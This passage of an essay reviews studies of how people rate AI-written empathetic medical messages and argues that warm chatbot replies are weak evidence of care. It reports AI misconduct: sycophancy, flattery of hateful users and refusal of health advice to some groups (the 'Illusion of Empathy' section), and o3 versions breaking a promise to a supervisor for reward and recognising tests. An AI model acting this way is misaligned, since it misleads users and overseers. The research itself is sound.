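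However, people also rate AI lower on qualities that require no feelings. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people the same answers to questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia. The AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as it lowered ratings of empathy (0.27). It had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand. The pattern was the same in a second study of 1,230 people in the UK, who were also less willing to follow advice they thought came from AI.

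Yin and colleagues found that people with a positive view of AI penalised its replies less, according to USC. Some of the penalty therefore probably comes from a general distrust of AI. If a positive view causes the smaller penalty, the penalty should shrink as more people come to like and trust AI.

Another possible explanation for the discount is that AI makes less effort. The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy is valuable partly because it is demanding, so giving it shows someone that they matter, and a chatbot's effortless reply can't show this. But Wenger and colleagues found that people rated AI's replies as more effortful than human ones in all four studies, by 0.23 to 0.78 points. Participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by how polished the text was. Either way, the discount can't simply come from readers noticing that AI makes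 less effort.

Effort could still count for more when it comes from a person. In Wenger and colleagues' second study, a one-point rise in perceived effort went with a 1.00-point rise in empathy for human replies and a 0.59-point rise for AI replies. Perry's 2026 conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, describes experiments that varied how much effort people put into telling their story and replying to it. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. But this link could be a halo effect, since readers who like a reply may also credit its writer with more effort.

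Perry has since extended the argument in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), proposing that people learn from empathy what to expect from a relationship. If a friend stays on the phone until midnight after your biopsy, you learn that the friend feels close to you and will probably help again. You learn much less from a message that AI wrote or edited, because your friend could have sent it after thinking about you for only a few seconds. In APS Observer, Desmond Ong similarly describes empathy as a way of building relationships that people can turn to later.

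People seem to discount messages when they suspect that AI helped write them. AI's lack of feelings doesn't explain this, because a friend who uses AI to polish a message still has feelings and may be very upset on your behalf. On Perry's account, people discount the message because AI's help makes it a less reliable guide to the friend's commitment.

Most participants in these experiments were hearing from strangers they would never meet, which is a weak point for Perry's account. They had no future relationship to predict, but they still preferred replies labeled as human. Perry could answer that people apply a habit from ordinary life even where it serves no purpose, which is plausible but makes the account harder to test.

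Researchers could separate the explanations by changing what they tell participants about the writer. They could tell some to expect another conversation with the same writer next week and others to expect no further contact. If empathy matters as a sign of commitment, the AI label should lower ratings more among people who expect to talk again. If the label lowers ratings because AI has no feelings, the drop should be about the same in both groups. To test the role of effort, researchers could tell participants that a human spent either ten seconds or ten minutes on the reply. If a reply supposedly written by a human in ten seconds scored no better than one labeled as AI-written, the missing effort could explain most of the drop in ratings.

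### Telling patients about AI drafts

Patients who aren't told that AI drafted a clinic's message are in a similar position to the group in Ruben and colleagues' experiment that read chatbot text under a physician's name. That group gave the highest empathy ratings of the four, 3.65, so a clinic that cares about its ratings has a reason not to disclose its use of AI. Based on the same figures, though, disclosure would remove only about a third of the gain, since chatbot text scored 1.07 points above the physicians' own replies without disclosure and 0.72 points above them with it.

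Clinics may not avoid even this loss by telling patients that a doctor reviewed the draft. Reis and colleagues tested a third label, which presented the advice as the joint work of a physician and AI. This label was accurate, since ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a physician had edited it. The joint label lowered empathy ratings by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the physician label, nearly the same drop as with the AI-only label. It also lowered reliability ratings by about as much.

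The participants imagined themselves in someone else's position, and the supposed doctor was a stranger on a digital health platform. Patients who know their doctor might be more forgiving of AI's help, or more disappointed by it. The recent trial in palliative care could provide better evidence, since comparing the half who were told about the AI with the half who weren't would show how disclosure affects seriously ill people.

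The wording of the disclosure may also matter. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more after being assured that humans would make the final decision. "Your doctor has read this message and agrees with the advice" is more specific than "Your doctor wrote this with the help of AI", which leaves it unclear who decided what. None of these experiments compared such wordings.

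Some patients may never see a disclosure. California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, requires health care providers to disclose when they use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how the patient can reach a person. But it exempts messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. The exemption covers the most common arrangement, in which a clinician checks an AI draft before sending it.

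Ruben and colleagues consider disclosure an ethical imperative even though it may lower ratings. Disclosure may also protect doctors who write their own messages. If patients know that clinics use AI but can't tell which messages it drafted, they may begin to suspect that any warm message came from AI. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that such suspicion makes a message seem less empathetic, so even messages written entirely by doctors could seem less empathetic.

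## What an empathetic reply shows about the system that wrote it

People who receive a kind message tend to draw a conclusion about the writer as well as the words. A patient may think that this doctor will look after me. Applied to a chatbot, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The reply reads as caring.
2. Writers whose replies read as caring usually do care.
3. So the chatbot is disposed to act for the reader's good.

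A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. An empathetic disposition would include acting for the reader's good even when the system does worse as a result, such as telling a patient something unwelcome and getting a lower rating for it.

The blinded ratings are good evidence for the first premise in most of the settings researchers have studied. The second premise comes from experience with people, and whether it holds for chatbots depends on how often a chatbot without such a disposition would write the same reply.

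### How far a warm reply should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of such a reply from a caring writer / chance of such a reply from an uncaring one)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means both kinds of writer produce the reply equally often, so the reply is no evidence either way. The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 50% chance that the writer cares.

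| Writer | Warm reply if caring | Warm reply if uncaring | Likelihood ratio | Chance of caring after one warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Chatbot trained for high ratings | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

Both chatbots in this example write warmly far more often than either doctor, so they would easily win an empathy comparison. But a warm reply from a chatbot is much weaker evidence of care than one from a doctor, because the uncaring chatbot writes warmly nearly as often as the caring one.

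Several warm replies from a chatbot are weaker evidence that it cares than they would be if they were independent, because the same training produced them all. Ten independent warm replies would raise the chance that it cares from 50% to about 63%. But if training made an uncaring chatbot reliably warm, the tenth reply adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

After a warm reply, a person's estimate of whether the chatbot cares should still depend mostly on what they thought beforehand. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it cared should move to 10.5%, and someone who started at 90% should move to about 90.5%. The reply is therefore weak evidence of care. It would be evidence against care only if uncaring systems wrote such replies more often than caring ones.

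### Why doctors and chatbots differ

Part of the difference is that writing a warm message takes effort for a busy doctor but not for a chatbot. An indifferent doctor with 30 messages to answer has a good reason to stop after two lines, so indifference often shows in the reply.

Readers also share a psychology with doctors. They know from their own lives that recognising distress, being moved by it and wanting to help often go together, so they can reasonably expect the same of another person. A chatbot learned its phrases from people in whom these things went together, but it could have learned the phrases alone. It may have something that functions like concern, but readers can't assume this by analogy with themselves.

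Selection during preference training probably matters most. If the judges like warmth, training would soon make a cold model write warmly, so a caring model and an uncaring one would both end up writing kindly. The template that recent models follow and Thornton's wisdom of the crowd are also ways to produce comforting text without concern for the reader.

Raters are probably not the only source of a model's agreeableness, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, every version with later training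 abandoned the answer more often than the version it came from. This included versions that had learned to imitate sample replies but had not yet gone through preference training.

Doctors also face some selection for sounding empathetic. Medical schools teach phrases of sympathy, and in one comparison patients' ratings of their doctors' empathy did not match the doctors' own accounts, so a ratio of 3 may be too high. The ratio would be even lower for a doctor who sends AI-drafted messages.

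### Sympathy for everyone

*The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some early evidence that warm wording and good conduct don't rise and fall together, as they should if the wording depended on the conduct. The researchers wrote messages as if from users with 65 different identities, including religions, disabilities and hateful ideologies. They sent these to 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without an instruction to be empathetic.

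In one message, the user insulted the chatbot, mentioned an identity and low self-esteem, and asked for a compliment. GPT-3.5 praised a Muslim user's strength and resilience. It also told an anti-Muslim user that making space for self-acceptance was admirable, and commended a homophobic user for self-reflection.

The instruction about tone could also change what the reply said. The researchers edited a Reddit post about the pointlessness of life so that its writer identified as a Nazi. GPT-3.5 answered with some sympathy and then condemned Nazi ideology. When they told it to respond empathetically, it sympathized but did not condemn the ideology.

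Kindness to someone with hateful views is not always a fault. A good counsellor might comfort a depressed extremist first and challenge their views later. But GPT-3.5, without being told to be empathetic, also suggested that "open-minded" would be a better word than "sensitive" for an anti-Muslim person, which is flattering and untrue.

The refusals weaken the inference more. When depressed, neurodivergent and fat users asked for advice about getting health care, GPT-4 said it was really sorry but could not help, and recommended talking to a professional or someone they trusted. It gave a neurotypical user 222 words of sympathy and advice, including six practical steps.

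Cuadra and colleagues then scored replies with a program that rates emotional warmth from 0 to 2. GPT-4 wrote 65 replies to the original version of the Reddit post when instructed to be empathetic. In 61, it apologised and declined to help in almost identical words, and the program gave these a 2. The other four listed things the person could do but didn't include "I'm sorry", and scored 1.

Human readers would probably notice a refusal that this program failed to detect, and these models are long out of date. But the example shows that a measure of warmth can score an apology higher than a helpful reply.

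### Training a model to be warmer

Researchers can test the connection more directly by making a model warmer and checking what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this with five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026).

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained several models on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the results were warmer. Then they asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

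| Version of the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, much higher than the average increases of 4.9 to 8.6 points for the four sets of questions, so that range presumably describes particular models and conditions.

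The training process alone does not seem to explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. All of them except Llama-8b also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

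In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, and included a control in which the replies kept their original tone. Training on the control replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Llama's score for avoiding common falsehoods, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between long training conversations and short test questions.

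Both teams could be right if mismatched training harms small models more. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models, and only their smallest model lost general knowledge.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues also suggests that warmth can do harm. This one used training examples closer to the test questions and compared uniformly warm replies with replies whose tone varied by topic. Uniform warmth lowered a score for honesty under pressure by 0.09 to 0.23 in all three models, and the varied tone scored higher each time. However, the varied set gave firm answers to people who wanted agreement, which may have taught the models more than tone. When the researchers rewarded a small model for empathy in a preliminary run, its empathy rose while its honesty and factual recall fell.

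Shi and colleagues found that adding emotion to a question improved honesty in all six model versions they tested but worsened medical reasoning in five. When a medical question was emotional, the untrained Llama sometimes referred the person to a crisis service instead of answering.

Both teams' explanations weaken the inference from warmth to good conduct. Making a model warmer can make it a worse adviser if Ibrahim and colleagues are right, while Shi and colleagues' account implies that a developer can add or remove warmth with little effect on accuracy. Either way, a reader can't infer much from a reply's warmth about whether its advice is sound. Accuracy is only part of acting for someone's good, however, and neither team tested whether a model would help when doing so required a sacrifice.

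### Siding with the grader

A model could also behave considerately for a reason that has little to do with the person it is helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from early and late in one reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely.

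The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but could finish only by breaking that promise.

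| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents shifted the late version's behaviour by 78 points and the early version's by 16. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern. Anyone who had seen only the late version that kept its promise 91% of the time would have thought it trustworthy.

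Højmark and colleagues did not study empathy, and they limit their claims to the situations they tested, most of which involved coding. So their result does not show that a chatbot comforting a patient is working out what a grader wants. A model can learn to write kindly because kind replies scored well, without representing a grader at all. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 in that case too, because it depends on whether training favoured warm text, not on whether the model seeks approval.

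The experiment shows that good behaviour can depend on what a model believes will earn a reward. As long as the grader rewards kindness, a model that cares about the patient and one that tries to satisfy the grader will write much the same reply. Their replies will differ only when the two goals conflict, and the rating studies were not designed to create such conflicts.

### Can AI empathise at all?

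*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2022) argues that AI cannot replace human empathy in health care. According to Schaich Borg and Read, the paper holds that conveying genuine care takes conscious attention to the patient. Perry, who also emphasises effort, argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy.

If AI can't have the feelings that empathy requires, no rating will show that it does, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. But the inference from chatbots' replies is about how they tend to act, and even proof that they have no feelings would leave that open. A system that feels nothing might reliably warn a patient about a dangerous combination of drugs, while a doctor who feels deeply for the patient forgets to.

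Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can empathise. They point out that ChatGPT does not tire, and in their informal tests it showed similar empathy to strangers and to members of different groups. This is close to what Cuadra and colleagues criticise, since a chatbot that is equally warm to everyone will also be warm to people who want approval for something cruel. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, and that an empathetic chatbot might manipulate people in its makers' interests.

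Whether a chatbot's reply helps the recipient is easier to answer than whether the chatbot cares. A frightened person who feels calmer after reading a kind reply has benefited, regardless of how the chatbot would behave in another situation. The empathy ratings are more relevant to this question, although most come from third parties, and Inzlicht and colleagues want more research on recipients. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton compares such benefits to those of a placebo and suggests that even a proven benefit might not settle whether people should use AI for empathy.

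But the reader may need more than comforting words. Schaich Borg and Read therefore ask which capacities each use of AI requires, and compare three medical roles.

| Role | What the system needs | What a rating of one reply can show |
|---|---|---|
| Answering medical questions | To express its understanding so that people accept the advice and ask again | Whether the reply seems understanding |
| Assisting an elderly or disabled person | An accurate grasp of what the person feels, believes and sometimes perceives | A little about feelings, almost nothing about the rest |
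| Providing care, as in therapy | Real feelings and concern that reliably lead to action, if patients need these to feel cared for | Almost nothing |

An assistant that guides a confused person home has to know whether that person has noticed the traffic, and a sympathetic tone can't replace that knowledge. Schaich Borg and Read also point out that some companies build empathetic chatbots mainly to keep customers, so a system can be good at reading feelings and still serve someone else's interests.

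Another approach is to look for care in the people and institutions behind the system. In *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat benevolence as a duty of clinicians, developers and institutions. They want a responsible professional to remain identifiable whenever advice needs clinical judgement. A patient could then rely on someone accountable for the message, even if nobody knows what the chatbot is disposed to do.

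### The best replies

A chatbot has to recognise distress before it can respond to it well, and a reply that picks out the particular thing a patient fears is fair evidence of that skill. An apology that would suit almost any message is much weaker evidence. The skill is also necessary for care, since a system that can't tell when someone is frightened can't reliably help with the fear. Evidence of the skill therefore rules out one way a chatbot might fail, but not others, because it is possible to recognise fear and exploit it, as a fraudster does.

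Another reply is that a developer who trains for warmth may also train for care. Some developers probably do, and the two goals are compatible. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a form of training that made models both warmer and safer. It also explains why warmth and safety usually conflict. Warmth and compliance with harmful requests each correspond to a direction inside a model, and if the two directions are close together, training that increases warmth also increases compliance. The training in the paper moved the directions further apart in all four models, though only modestly in some.

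This would make warmth informative if developers who did not train for care rarely trained for warmth. But users like warmth, so a developer who only wants to keep customers also has a reason to train for it. If 95% of developers who train for care and 90% of the others also train for warmth, the likelihood ratio is again 1.06. A reader would learn much more from an account of the training and from tests of the model's conduct. If that evidence is good, it still counts even though the warm reply is uninformative.

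The strongest counterargument is that writing kindly is itself a disposition. Many chatbots do little except write, so how they write is a large part of how they treat people. A chatbot that is patient with a lonely person every night is behaving well in one respect, and the ratings support the claim that chatbots tend to write this way.

The original, broader conclusion covered what the system would do when helping the reader required something other than kind words. In Cuadra and colleagues' tests, the chatbots kept offering kind words after they stopped helping. This gap between tone and help matters more as developers let chatbots book appointments, search records and send messages, because a chatbot that can act has more ways to help or harm someone that its tone doesn't reveal.

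### Observations that would tell more

A better test would use situations in which a caring system and an approval-seeking one should behave differently. For example, a patient with a cold might be upset, want antibiotics, and give a low rating to any reply that advises against them. If a caring chatbot would give the honest advice 80% of the time and an uncaring one 30% (these numbers are also invented), the likelihood ratio is about 2.7. One honest reply would then raise the probability that the chatbot cares from 50% to 73%, nearly as large a shift as the doctor's warm reply produced.

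Ibrahim and colleagues' questions, in which a user expresses sadness and a false belief, are a simple version of this test. But counting how often a model switches to the user's answer can mislead, because the count depends on both how strongly the model favored its original answer and how far the user's suggestion shifted it. Yao and colleagues measure these separately. They take the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for its own answer and its probability for the answer the user suggests. The value before the suggestion measures how strongly the model favored its answer, and the fall afterward measures the effect of the suggestion.

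Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's 10%. Its firmness is the log of the ratio, ln(0.80/0.10), or 2.08. After the user speaks, the probabilities are 50% and 40%, so firmness drops to 0.22. The push is the size of that drop, 1.86. The model keeps its answer, although the user has removed most of its lead. A second, less certain model that goes from 45% against 40% to 40% against 45% changes its answer after a push of only 0.24. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, although the user moved it much less.

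Researchers could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to empathy. One copy of a chatbot would learn that graders reward comfort and agreement while patients want frank advice, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies gave a frightened patient the same frank and gentle advice, the behaviour would not depend much on beliefs about the grader. A large difference between their replies would suggest that it did depend on those beliefs.

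Other tests could examine caring actions that earn no warm rating from the person they help. A chatbot that summarises a record for a clinician might find an overlooked test result that matters to the patient, who will never see or rate the summary. A companion app might have to choose between continuing a pleasant conversation and encouraging a lonely user to ring a friend.

Passing such tests would still not prove that a model cares. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a test of this kind and chose the answer they predicted the testers wanted. Developers can also train a model on the test situations, and uncaring models would then pass nearly as often as caring ones. The tests would therefore need to be new to the model and hard to distinguish from its ordinary work.
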